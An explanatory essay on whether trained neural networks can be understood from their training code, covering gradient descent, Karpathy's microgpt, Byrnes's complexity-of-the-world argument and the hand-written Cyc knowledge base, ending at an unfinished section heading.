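# Can a deep-learning system be understood from its source code?

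## Training code, data and learned weights

Deep learning is a way of making software in which a programmer writes code that adjusts a large set of numbers, and the software uses the adjusted numbers to perform its task. Chatbots, image classifiers and the programs that beat professional Go players were all built this way. The numbers are the weights of a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training means running examples through the network, measuring the error in its outputs and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error.

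People can read a deep-learning system's training code, which a person wrote, far better than its weights, which store whatever the network has learned, for instance that tires are usually black. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights. According to the complexity-of-the-world argument, this difference is unavoidable because there is too much everyday knowledge to write by hand. Whether the argument holds depends partly on what counts as reading. A program or a model is legible when a competent person can say what each part does and what follows from it, and inscrutable when nobody can.

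### The ingredients of a trained model

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a deep-learning system into an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. *microgpt* (2026), by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, contains all four in a single file of 200 lines, written in plain Python without outside libraries and short enough to read in one sitting. It trains a tiny model related to those behind ChatGPT on about 32,000 first names, and the model then produces new names one letter at a time.

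The architecture is the fixed sequence of operations in the network. It determines how many weights there are and where each one enters the calculation, but not their values. In microgpt, the network turns each letter into a list of 16 numbers, combines that list with information from earlier letters, and outputs 27 scores, one for each letter of the alphabet and one for a marker that separates names. This takes 4,192 weights. Karpathy calls the weights "parameters", as many people in the field do, and describes them as "the knowledge of the model".

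The data are the examples, here the list of names. The task is expressed as a loss function, which turns the network's performance on the data into a single number, where lower is better. Language models mostly train on the cross-entropy loss. The network gives a probability to every possible next symbol, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next symbol. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, and grows without limit as the probability falls toward 0. A network that gives equal probability to 27 symbols has a loss of about 3.3, which is roughly microgpt's loss at the start of training.

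The update rule specifies how the weights change in response to the loss. Programmers usually set the starting weights to small random numbers, and they also shuffle the examples. A computer generates random numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from one number, the seed, so setting the seed also determines the starting weights and the order of the data. In Karpathy's *microgpt.py*, one line sets the seed to 42.

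The training code contains the architecture, the loss function and the update rule. It expresses the learning algorithm, a procedure that takes data and starting values and returns weights. The trained model is the architecture together with its final weights. A person who types a question into a chatbot runs a trained model. The loss function and the update rule are used only during training, so the company that operates the chatbot could delete both without changing its answers.

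### One step of gradient descent

The basic update rule is gradient descent:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

or, in symbols, θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ). Here θ (theta) stands for the whole list of weights before the step and θ′ for the list after it. L(θ) is the loss that the network has with the weights θ. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The minus sign therefore moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η (eta) is a number chosen by the programmer that sets the size of the step.

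A very small model might have three weights and one sentence to complete, "tires are ___". Each weight is the score for one possible answer: black, red or white. The model turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. All the scores start at 0, so each color has a probability of 1/3, and the loss on the word "black" is −log(1/3), or about 1.10.

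Now the training data supply one example, "tires are black". For softmax with cross-entropy the gradient has a convenient form. The entry for each score is the probability that the model gave to that answer, minus 1 if the answer was the right one. For black this comes to 1/3 − 1 = −2/3, and for red and white it is 1/3. With a learning rate of 1, one step gives these values:

| | black | red | white |
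|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gradient | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Score after | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Probability after | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The loss has dropped from 1.10 to 0.55. A second step on the same example would bring the probability of black to about 0.72.

The code that does this contains neither the word "tires" nor any rule about colors. If the example had been "tires are red", the same code would have produced a model that gives red a probability of 0.58. The "usually" in "tires are usually black" also comes from the data. If nine in ten sentences use "black" and one uses "white", the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those proportions, so with small steps and enough repetition they settle near 0.9 for black and 0.1 for white.

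The toy model is easy to read because each weight belongs to one answer. A real network computes its score for "black" after "tires" from weights that it also uses to complete every other sentence. Backpropagation finds the gradient in this case. It starts at the loss and works backward through every operation, multiplying rates of change along the way, until each weight has its own entry in the gradient. Most practitioners also refine the plain rule without changing its principle. Karpathy's program uses Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to steady the direction and adjust the size of each step.

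Over 1,000 such steps, with one name per step, microgpt's loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37. The trained model then produces the real name "anna" and the name-like strings "kamon", "vialan" and "karia". The code contains no rule about what names sound like. To train a model on short sentences about tires instead, someone would only need to replace the list of names.

### How much code, and how many weights

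The length of the training code depends little on the size of the network. In microgpt, one number sets the network's width and another sets how many layers of operations it has. Changing the width from 16 to 1,600 and the layers from 1 to 48 would raise the number of weights from 4,192 to about 1.47 billion, close to the 1.6 billion of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. The file would still have 200 lines, but it would run far too slowly to be useful. Much of the extra code in serious projects is there to increase speed.

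Karpathy's *nanochat*, a more practical program, is still fairly short, covering every step from raw text to a chatbot on a web page in around 8,000 lines (Willison, 2025). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets it as a student exercise and puts the cost of training a model of GPT-2's ability at $48, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. It also stresses that every gradient update and design decision is visible. A student could indeed inspect any of them, but a full record of the changes to the weights would not do much to explain the trained model.

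Companies often publish a model's weights but not its data or training code, and such a model is called open-weight. A fully open model comes with all three. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, makes some of the best-known fully open models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the training data, code and final weights of a family of language models, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. According to the model card, Ai2's *Olmo 3 1125 32B*, the larger base model has 32 billion weights, and its main stage of training ran through 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Reading the weights at one per second, without stopping, would take about a thousand years. The card also gives a one-line command that launches a single pretraining script.

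Ai2's script sits inside a larger library of training code, and the institute keeps further programs for cleaning the data and removing duplicates, so the full code is much longer than 200 lines. But people wrote all of it for other people to read and maintain, and it does not have to grow as the model learns more. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026), for example, describes a single three-stage recipe that produced five models, ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights.

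Producing the weights from the code also takes considerable time. Ettinger and colleagues report that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step, using a cluster of 1,024 specialized processors. They estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour. The computation set the values of the weights and did not change the code.

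### How ordinary software differs

In most software a programmer wrote the rules that produce the behavior. Lillicrap and Kording use tic-tac-toe as an example. The game has 255,168 possible courses of play, but a player who follows three rules, in order of importance, never loses. A programmer can write those rules down, and a reader can then point to the rule behind each of the program's moves.

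A conventional program for answering questions about colors might contain a line that returns "black" if the object is a tire. If someone complains that this is wrong for a tire with white sidewalls, the programmer can find the line and add an exception. A trained model has no such line. Its developers can train it further on examples of white sidewalls, but this adjusts weights that also affect other answers, so they have to test afterward whether anything else has changed.

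A bank may depend on millions of lines of ordinary software that accumulated over decades, and no single employee may understand all of it. Still, somebody wrote each rule for some purpose, and often recorded that purpose in a name or comment. In a deep-learning system, people also wrote the network's operations and the update rule, and know why they are there, but they did not write whatever makes the network produce "black" after "tires are".

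### Three questions about understanding

"Does anyone understand this system?" can mean at least three things: whether anyone knows how the system learns, what it has learned, or why it gave a particular output. Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others.

The training code is the right place to look for how a system learns, and anyone can read it if the model is fully open. Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden" and point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. They say learning is hard to understand because the architecture, data, task and learning rule interact in complex ways, and that practitioners found most of their methods by trial and error. So a person may know exactly what happens at each step without being able to explain why thousands of steps produce a good model.

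What a system has learned is a question about the trained model. For example, one might want to know whether it contains the fact that tires are usually black, and whether it also contains the fact that early car tires were pale. Asking the model is often sensible, but it only covers the questions that somebody thought to ask.

A narrower question is why a model gave a particular output. Suppose a model completes "The tires on her new bicycle are" with "red". Perhaps the word "bicycle" mattered, or "new", or some pattern no person would have thought of. The training code is the same whichever color comes out, so it cannot explain on its own why the model produced "red". Lillicrap and Kording made the same complaint about image classifiers in 2019. They could inspect every weight and operation, but they could not say how a network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights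 and operations.

They concluded that researchers should put the learning process first. They argue that someone who has only the finished weights can use the network for little beyond the task it already performs, while someone who knows the architecture, the loss function and the learning rule can build variants and apply them to new problems. This seems right for an engineer who wants to make the next model. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the current model, who needs to know about its existing weights.

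Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what computation a trained network performs by studying its weights and internal activity. Simon and colleagues liken this research to biology and hope that a mathematical theory of the training process will complement it as a kind of physics.

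## The argument from the complexity of the world

Researchers need mechanistic interpretability because nobody wrote down what a trained network knows. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that engineers could have avoided this problem by choosing some other kind of AI with readable knowledge instead of neural networks. Byrnes (2025) asks in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* whether the human-written source code of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would contain facts like "tires are usually black".

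Byrnes finds it unrealistic for the source code to contain facts such as that tires are usually black, and adds that such code would be too long and complicated for anyone to understand. There are many types of tires, some are not black, and the black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. If the source code does not contain such facts, it has to define an algorithm that learns them. That algorithm might well be simple and legible, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, the language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020, and people who complain about inscrutable AI count GPT-3 as an example.

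The argument has these premises and this conclusion:

1. An AGI needs an enormous number of everyday facts, along with their exceptions.
2. Either people write these facts into the source code, or the system learns them.
3. If people write them, the source code becomes too long and complicated to understand.
4. If the system learns them, the source code can be short and legible, but the trained model then holds the same mass of facts and is too complicated to understand.
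5. Therefore, some part of an AGI will be inscrutable either way.

Byrnes states only half of the fourth premise. He points out that a legible learning algorithm did not make GPT-3 legible, and he leaves the reader to infer that the same will happen to any other system that learns. One system trained in one way cannot establish that. The conclusion follows only if knowledge too complicated to write legibly is also too complicated to learn legibly. This is plausible, but somebody who hopes for a better kind of AI would reject it.

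### Yudkowsky's complaint

Byrnes was trying to understand a 2022 tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The tweet was about securing AI against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something its developers tried to prevent. Yudkowsky objected to the billions of inscrutable numbers inside such models. Byrnes could not tell what Yudkowsky would have preferred, so he went through the tweet's main words one at a time, asking whether the complaint depended on each.

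Replacing matrices (tables of numbers) and floating point (the usual computer format for numbers with a fractional part) with another format would not by itself make the system understandable. Byrnes imagines a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with 175 billion arrows and no labels. A reader would learn that node 484280985 connects to node 687664334 with a weight of 0.034, but would not understand the system any better.

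Byrnes considers a smaller model, with 175,000 numbers rather than billions, and concludes that everyday knowledge could not possibly fit in it. An average adult knows 20,000 words, which would leave fewer than nine numbers per word to cover what the word means, how to use it, and every fact and exception about the thing it names.

The phrase "mortal humans" suggested a gloomier reading. Yudkowsky may have thought that any AGI would contain masses of inscrutable numbers, that people as they are now could never make it safe, and that they should therefore stop AI research until they find a way to make humans smarter. But Byrnes had the impression that Yudkowsky regarded using inscrutable numbers as a bad decision rather than inevitable. He also allowed that the tweet may have been an offhand remark that doesn't merit so much thought.

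The complexity-of-the-world argument conflicts with the complaint only if Yudkowsky meant that developers made a bad decision. Others have read him that way. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, 1a3orn (2023) writes that Yudkowsky and others state or strongly imply in several places that researchers should look for a more readable alternative to huge trained matrices. Lawfare reports that Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares describes general-purpose AI systems as "grown, not crafted" and counts this among the main sources of danger. Byrnes could accept that description, but he asks whether anyone could have crafted a system with the same abilities.

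### From a forum comment to a dilemma

The tire example first appeared in a debate over whether some kinds of AI are easier to read than neural networks. Wentworth (2022) argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that systems built from logic or probability have no real advantage, partly because the labels on their parts explain less than they seem to. In a comment, Byrnes agreed with the main point but found the title too strong. He proposed counting the unlabeled numbers each approach needs for the same problem. If deep learning needed a quadrillion and the alternative needed a trillion, the alternative would be easier to read in some technical sense, but nobody could read either.

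He then imagined researchers scaling up one of these alternatives into a model of the whole world. It would have to cover the color of tires, the American rule against wearing white after Labor Day, and the kinds of math problem where the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is worth trying. People could read existing models of this type, which handled things like handwritten characters. Byrnes suggested that a model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated, and he expected that people would be unable to read it.

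In May 2025 Byrnes turned the example into a question about source code, in a reply to *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025). Wyeth had examined the hope that a short and beautiful algorithm for intelligence would also be safe. He thought that such an algorithm probably exists, but that it would learn and modify itself until "eventually it looks like noise", and that having started out short might then not make it any safer. His reasons came mostly from the theory of computation. Byrnes replied that he knew less about algorithms and that his own argument "centers instead on the complexity of the world", and then stated the dilemma in almost its final form.

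In his reply, he also made a concession that he left out when he posted the dilemma separately in August. He granted that a learning process could be more legible than the current one, since it is unclear, for example, why neural networks do so well on examples they never saw in training. But he thought this had more to do with the theory of learning algorithms than with the form in which they store knowledge. A complete theory of why training works might therefore leave the weights as hard to read as before.

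### Balloons, tic-tac-toe and Go

Lillicrap and Kording had made much the same argument in 2019, writing for neuroscientists. They asked why a network that performs as well as a person is so hard to describe briefly when the code that trains it is so short. They gave the example of balloons, which adults know are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children and clowns, and are red in a famous song. People probably aren't born knowing this, and they couldn't work it out from general principles, since a perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal that clowns carry balloons. Lillicrap and Kording call such facts incompressible, meaning that no one could recover them from a much shorter description.

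They estimate that people can recognize about 30,000 categories of objects and know more than a few bytes, possibly megabytes, about each one. The total could then be anything from about 100 kilobytes to 30 gigabytes or more, too wide a range to settle how large a model has to be. Their argument depends only on the weaker claim that the facts are numerous and do not follow from one another.

Games show the same contrast in a simpler setting. Tic-tac-toe needs only its three rules, but for Go, a board game with a much larger board, nobody knows a compact way to judge who is ahead in a position. People have long tried to explain good play in instructional books and have largely failed. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good Go play as heavy-tailed, meaning that a player who has learned any small number of them would still improve considerably by learning the rest.

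They also point to the number of possible games. Even if one counts only reasonably probable games, with 800 moves and 100 options at each, there are 10<sup>1600</sup>. A rule that excluded half of them would make almost no difference, since it would take more than 5,300 such halvings to leave a single game. This is weaker evidence than the failure of the books, because a game that can be played in an enormous number of ways can still have a short perfect strategy. In Nim, where players take turns removing objects from heaps, one line of arithmetic gives the winning move however large the heaps are. Go may have no such shortcut, but the number of possible games does not prove that.

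Attempts to shrink trained networks provide more direct evidence. In a method called distillation, researchers train a small network to imitate a large one. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks for ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories, did not readily shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, though they cite one possible exception. People still could not understand the shrunken networks. Lillicrap and Kording expect a system with a person's abilities to be less compressible than a network that only recognizes objects or only plays Go, because it would have to do both and much else.

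This is why they put the learning process first. The code that makes a network can be reduced to short equations and recipes, but the data cannot. Someone could read out every label in a collection of photographs and describe every picture, and the listener would still not grasp the collection as a whole. They expected the same of brains. Human DNA can hold at most about 6 billion bits, much of which is repetitive or unrelated to the brain, so the rules by which a brain grows and learns may be compact even if its learned connections are not. They suggested that neuroscientists ask how the brain "learns to work" instead of how it works.

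Byrnes drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same premise. Lillicrap and Kording see the short training code as good news and recommend less attention to what a system has learned. Byrnes gives the short code little weight, since GPT-3's training code was also short and nobody felt reassured. In 2022, he said that probabilistic models of the whole world would leave people in serious trouble over interpretability and that researchers should start on the problem right away.

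### Between writing and learning

The second premise allows only two options, but many systems combine written and learned parts. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, combined a neural network with tree search, a procedure that tries out sequences of moves and replies. According to *limits to legibility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a person can follow the tree search because its reasoning is just a series of board positions. The network supplies something more like a feeling about how promising a position is. That feeling depends on a huge number of past games and is extremely difficult to trace back to any of them. People could therefore see part of AlphaGo's reasoning, "but not the most important part".

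A hybrid design can make the learned part of a system smaller, but in this case the programmers wrote the part that was easy to write and left the rest to training. To refute the argument, someone would have to build a hybrid with broad everyday knowledge whose learned part was small enough or orderly enough to read.

A program can also consult a reference work while it runs. If someone asks it about tires, it can look up an encyclopedia article that a person wrote, so "tires are usually black" is in neither its source code nor its weights. The advantage is that anyone can read and correct the article. But the program still has to recognize when the color of a tire matters, find the right article and understand it. If it sees a photograph of a brown tire, it has to work out that the tire is probably black but covered in mud. Lillicrap and Kording cite research suggesting that people know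 more than a megabyte of information about their own language alone, and a program that cannot yet read cannot get that knowledge from an encyclopedia.

Another possibility is to build the system out of logic or probability instead of neural networks. A commenter on Wentworth's post observed that such systems can solve any problem that deep learning can, if only because a programmer could construct a neural network inside a logical system. But they cannot do so if a human writes the whole structure by hand. They too would have to generate most of their content automatically, which puts them on the learning side of the dilemma.

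### Size and legibility

The third and fourth premises both assume that a body of knowledge is inscrutable because it is large. An encyclopedia is a counterexample. No one has read all of a large one, but a competent reader can open it anywhere and say what a sentence means. If the source code of an AGI were a list of 50 million sentences like "tires are usually black", each sentence would be readable.

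The difficulty would begin when the program used them. Being legible also means that someone can say what follows from each part. What follows from "tires are usually black" depends on other sentences about mud, bicycles, old cars and photographs taken at night. A programmer who changed one of these sentences could not easily predict which answers would change. Byrnes's case against handwritten knowledge therefore rests more on exceptions and their interactions than on length. The best test of his argument is the experience of people who have tried to write everyday knowledge by hand, above all in the long-running Cyc project.

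Some very large systems are easy to describe. Physicists can predict a great deal about a container of gas from its temperature and pressure, even though it has an astronomical number of atoms. Neuroscientists sometimes cite this case in the hope of finding an equally short description of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep hardly any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry effects that go back to the animal's birth. Facts do not seem interchangeable either. A physicist can average over atoms, but averaging a fact about tires with a fact about balloons is useless.

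This argument works well against anyone who expects a short description of everything a network can do, but less well against someone who would accept a long description divided into useful parts. Lillicrap and Kording say that, at least so far, compactness has been necessary for what they call meaningful understanding. By that standard, a large and incompressible model is inscrutable almost by definition. But a mechanic can understand a car without a short formula for it, by knowing what each component does and which one to check when something goes wrong. The complexity of the world does not settle whether a trained model's weights divide up in a similar way, which is a question for mechanistic interpretability.

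### Difficulty that the world does not explain

Even if the facts about the world make every capable system hard to read, the method of learning could make it harder still. Lillicrap and Kording mention a case that suggests this, in which researchers could not readily turn networks that recognize handwritten digits into a form people find readable. These networks are among the simplest in the field and have only ten categories to tell apart. There is much less to know about ten digits than about the whole world, so the amount of knowledge is probably not the reason. The complexity of the world may still contribute, since people write the digit 7 in many ways and there may be no short description of them all.

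1a3orn attributes nearly all the difficulty to the subject matter, and predicts that any model that could predict human text as well as the best neural networks would be hard to interpret at first. Nobody had built the systems this prediction was about. To test the prediction, researchers would need two systems with about the same knowledge in different forms, such as a neural network and a computer-written program in a symbolic language.

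A fact can be easy or hard to find depending on how a system stores it. A system could keep "tires are usually black" in one place, under a label, whereas each weight in a neural network contributes to many answers. The complexity of the world sets a minimum on how much there is to read, but it doesn't determine how well the material is organized. Yudkowsky's complaint could therefore still hold if it is about bad organization. Byrnes had already accepted in 2022 that learned programs might be easier to read than neural networks, and denied only that they would be easy enough.

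The dilemma is also about facts, and it leaves open whether a system's goals could be legible. Some readers think legible goals are what Yudkowsky wanted all along. The dilemma does not imply that people can never understand a learned model. One of Byrnes's readings of the tweet is that 175 billion numbers are acceptable in themselves, and that the problem is that interpretability research is immature. Lillicrap and Kording remark that many seemingly impossible things have turned out to be possible, and that a network should be far easier to understand than a brain, since researchers have all the information about it and can run any experiment they like. They also consider that the task may be impossible, in which case they would like a proof, or that only some future superhuman AI will manage it.

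They even describe what success might look like. Researchers might discover an intermediate language, between the training code and the raw weights, that would let a programmer write a powerful image-recognition network directly, without training it. They had no such language in 2019, but if one were found, a person could write down what such a network otherwise has to learn, and the choice between writing and learning would be less stark.

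## Attempts to write everyday knowledge by hand

Anyone can write down that tires are usually black, and doing the same for every other familiar object would not take long. Lillicrap and Kording take their figure of 30,000 object categories from the psychologist Irving Biederman. Linguists usually count 11 basic color words in English: black, white, gray, red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink and brown. Picking one of 11 equally likely words takes log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits, so a table with one typical color per object needs

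30,000 × 3.46 ≈ 104,000 bits ≈ 13 kilobytes.

This covers only the colors, listed in a fixed order of objects. Adding a ten-letter name for each object would take about 300 kilobytes more, and the whole table would still be smaller than most phone photos. One person could fill in the colors in about 83 hours at ten seconds per entry, so typical colors alone would not prevent someone from writing an AGI by hand.

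The table leaves out a great deal, though. Its entry for bananas is yellow, which is wrong for unripe ones. A whitewall tire has two colors, but the table has room for only one. Red paint fades to pink, a white shirt looks red under a red stage lamp, and shirts have no typical color. If the author allows for ten ages, ten states of wear and ten kinds of lighting, each object needs 1,000 entries, and the table grows to 30 million entries, or about 13 megabytes. A phone could store that easily, but at ten seconds per entry, writing it would take one person about 40 years of full-time work. Objects also have weights, smells, prices and uses, as well as relations to one another, and 30,000 kinds of object form about 450 million pairs.

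Many cells in such a table follow from rules, so nobody would need to fill in each one by hand. A red lamp, for example, has the same effect on a white plate as on a white shirt. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) show how much work a rule can save with an example from Cyc, the largest attempt to write common sense by hand, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. It would take around a hundred million statements to say that no moose is a mouse, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common types of living things. Cyc's developers instead wrote one rule: two biological groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

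When everyday knowledge is written as rules, the main difficulty is thinking of each rule, finding its exceptions and checking what happens when it combines with the others, rather than the amount of typing.

### Expert systems and unstated knowledge

Programmers had met this difficulty before Cyc, in much narrower subjects. An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist by applying if-then rules. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. To build an expert system, a programmer interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on test cases and went back to the specialist with the mistakes. Computers could apply the rules quickly enough, but getting the rules out of people was slow. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the field, called this problem the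 knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

The finished systems were also brittle. Lenat liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed measles from a description of his rusty car. Its rules about reddish spots may have worked well for patients, but nobody had added the fact that cars do not catch diseases.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described a deeper form of the problem in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that a person can pick out a friend's face from a huge number of others but usually cannot explain how. Interviewing that person will not produce the rule, because they do not have it in words.

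Some knowledge goes unstated simply because it is too obvious to mention. Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. If you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Reference books omit such facts, but a patient person can write them down once someone points them out.

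"Tires are usually black" is easy to state in this way, but recognizing a tire in a photograph is closer to Polanyi's case. Lenat and Marcus similarly concede that ordinary language may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. A hand-written knowledge base can therefore contain the fact about tires and still not help find one.

### Writing an assertion in Cyc

Lenat planned to write by hand only enough common sense for Cyc to start reading English. Cyc would then learn the rest from books and conversation, and eventually run its own experiments. So even Cyc was meant to end up on the learning side of Byrnes's dilemma.

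According to *Cyc*, Liu's independent history of the project, Lenat's team first planned to encode about 30,000 encyclopedia articles and estimated that this would take 150 person-years. The team soon realized that the program lacked the obvious facts that an encyclopedia leaves out.

The team therefore looked at ordinary sentences for knowledge that the writer had taken for granted. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a horse that someone led into a barn "while its head was still wet". The reader knows that "its" refers to the horse. If "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. An employee would note that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then look for the broadest version that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads". The employee would then add that a horse has only one head, keeps the same one for life, and does not share it with another horse. Software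 could help an employee generalize from "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts", but a person still had to decide where to stop, since different objects can share an owner or a price.

The employee then wrote the assertion in CycL, a formal language based on logic. In the simplified notation that Lenat and Marcus use, the color of tires and one exception could look like this:

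Default: (∀x) is-a(x, Tire) ⇒ color(x, Black)

Exception: (∀x) (is-a(x, Tire) ∧ madeBefore(x, 1900)) ⇒ color(x, White)

The first line means that every tire is black. The second means that every tire from before 1900 is white. In strict logic, the two lines contradict each other for a tire from 1898. Cyc treats nearly all its assertions as true only by default, so it collects the arguments for each answer and applies further rules to decide between them. One of those rules is to choose the more specific argument, which here gives white. Someone could add a further exception for an old tire that a museum had painted black.

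Each assertion also belongs to one or more contexts, which Cyc's builders call microtheories. The assertion that Jedi exist, for example, is true in the context of *Star Wars* but not in the context of the real world. Contexts also save effort, because an assertion in the context of 2023 does not need to repeat the year. An author could put the pale tires in a context for the nineteenth century instead of writing an exception.

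### What Cyc cost and what it achieved

Lenat and Marcus estimate that the work took 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of hand-written assertions. Liu gives totals of about 30 million assertions and $200 million. Together, these figures work out to roughly $7 and eight minutes of work per assertion. By Liu's estimates, the cost per assertion fell from about $5 until 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. Perhaps the existing knowledge had made new knowledge easier to add, as Lenat had hoped. Or the later assertions may have been simpler, since by then the company was mostly encoding business rules that its customers had already written down.

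Cycorp, the company Lenat formed to continue the project, found that larger teams generally produced less in total because the work lost coherence. In 2001 Lenat expected Cyc to have 100 million assertions by 2007, which he thought would match a typical person's knowledge. Two decades later it had less than a third of that number.

Cyc found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work for banks, including a search for insider trading in which Cyc flagged a possible case. An organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc contained the assumption that people who sit together know each other. Cycorp's staff still interviewed specialists and read company documents for each new customer, as the builders of expert systems had.

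Lenat and Marcus also describe a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group. Statistical methods had produced many doubtful links between genetic mutations and diseases. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link, and the researchers could then check the steps against patient records. According to Lenat, 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer questions for the clinic were already in the system before the project began. This is the company's own figure, but if it is correct, the general knowledge was useful.

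Most outside judgments are harsh. Liu considers the project a failure and finds no evidence that Cyc ever came close to general intelligence. In his admiring obituary, *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus acknowledges that many people who know of Cyc dismiss it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls its reception outside Cycorp lukewarm and suggests this may be because the system is closed. Cycorp kept most of its work private and did not publish a systematic evaluation. In 1995 Lenat wrote that experience would show whether applications needed something like Cyc. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* quotes this remark and says the question is still open 30 years later.

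Cyc clearly fell short of Lenat's goal, but it is harder to say why. Lenat and Marcus admit that its knowledge was often not broad or deep enough and that its grasp of English was worse than a chatbot's. Cyc's developers may have written down too little knowledge, or they may have written down enough but lacked a way to connect it to language. Either way, 2,000 person-years of careful work did not produce a system that could read, which is good evidence that writing common sense by hand is impractical, though it does not prove that 20,000 person-years would also fail.

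### Could people read the result?

Cyc is also a test of Byrnes's prediction that hand-written knowledge would be too complicated to understand. People could understand Cyc's individual assertions, because CycL has names like "Tire" and "Black" where a neural network has unlabeled numbers, and Cyc could turn any assertion into stilted but readable English.

Cyc could also show how it reached an answer. Lenat and Marcus give the example of asking whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program starts by assuming that the person is not smiling, then applies general rules that a daughter is a child, people love their children, a first step is an accomplishment, the accomplishments of people you love make you happy, and happy people smile. After several steps it reaches a contradiction and rejects the assumption. Cyc can present these steps as its explanation,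 along with the source of each rule it used.

Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long, and they warn that long chains of usually true statements can go wrong. If each of 100 steps holds 99 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole chain holds only about 37 percent of the time. A reader could therefore check a complete record of the argument, find every step reasonable, and still reach a false conclusion.

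Predicting what Cyc would conclude was much harder than following its argument afterward. Its builders estimated that a single step of reasoning from the existing assertions could generate tens of billions of new ones, and that a few more steps would give trillions of trillions. People could not review these in advance. Liu retells an early case in which Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it. Its builders had correctly written that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but had not thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

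When an employee entered an assertion, the software flagged existing ones that seemed to contradict it. Lenat and Marcus say this was usually welcome, since it showed that the two assertions belonged in different contexts. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts. These kept contradictory assertions apart, but a reader who wanted to know what followed from "tires are usually black" also had to know which contexts applied. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who studied a research edition of Cyc in 2010, found that even a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right context for a piece of knowledge.

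The need for speed also made Cyc more complicated. A general theorem prover can in principle work on any statement in the language, but it was far too slow. Cyc's builders added reasoners for particular kinds of problem, such as solving quadratic equations or balancing chemical equations. There were 20 of them by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Many used their own copies of the knowledge, stored in other formats. People could read each reasoner, but whether Cyc answered a question could depend on which reasoners applied and how much time they had.

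Lenat wrote in a footnote that his team had kept Cyc's general theorem prover as a last resort. They eventually noticed that more than a million questions in a row had reached it and timed out, and older records showed that this had been happening for decades. When they switched it off, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran faster. The team had written the theorem prover and understood how it worked, but had not realized that it contributed nothing.

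Cyc was much easier to read than a network's weights, especially for someone asking why it gave a particular answer. Byrnes was wrong if he meant that hand-written common sense would look like noise, but he was closer to the truth about how hard its consequences are to predict, since they surprised even the people who wrote it. Cyc was also far less capable than the system he had in mind, and a system with much more knowledge would presumably have had more interactions to check.

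### Where hand-written models work

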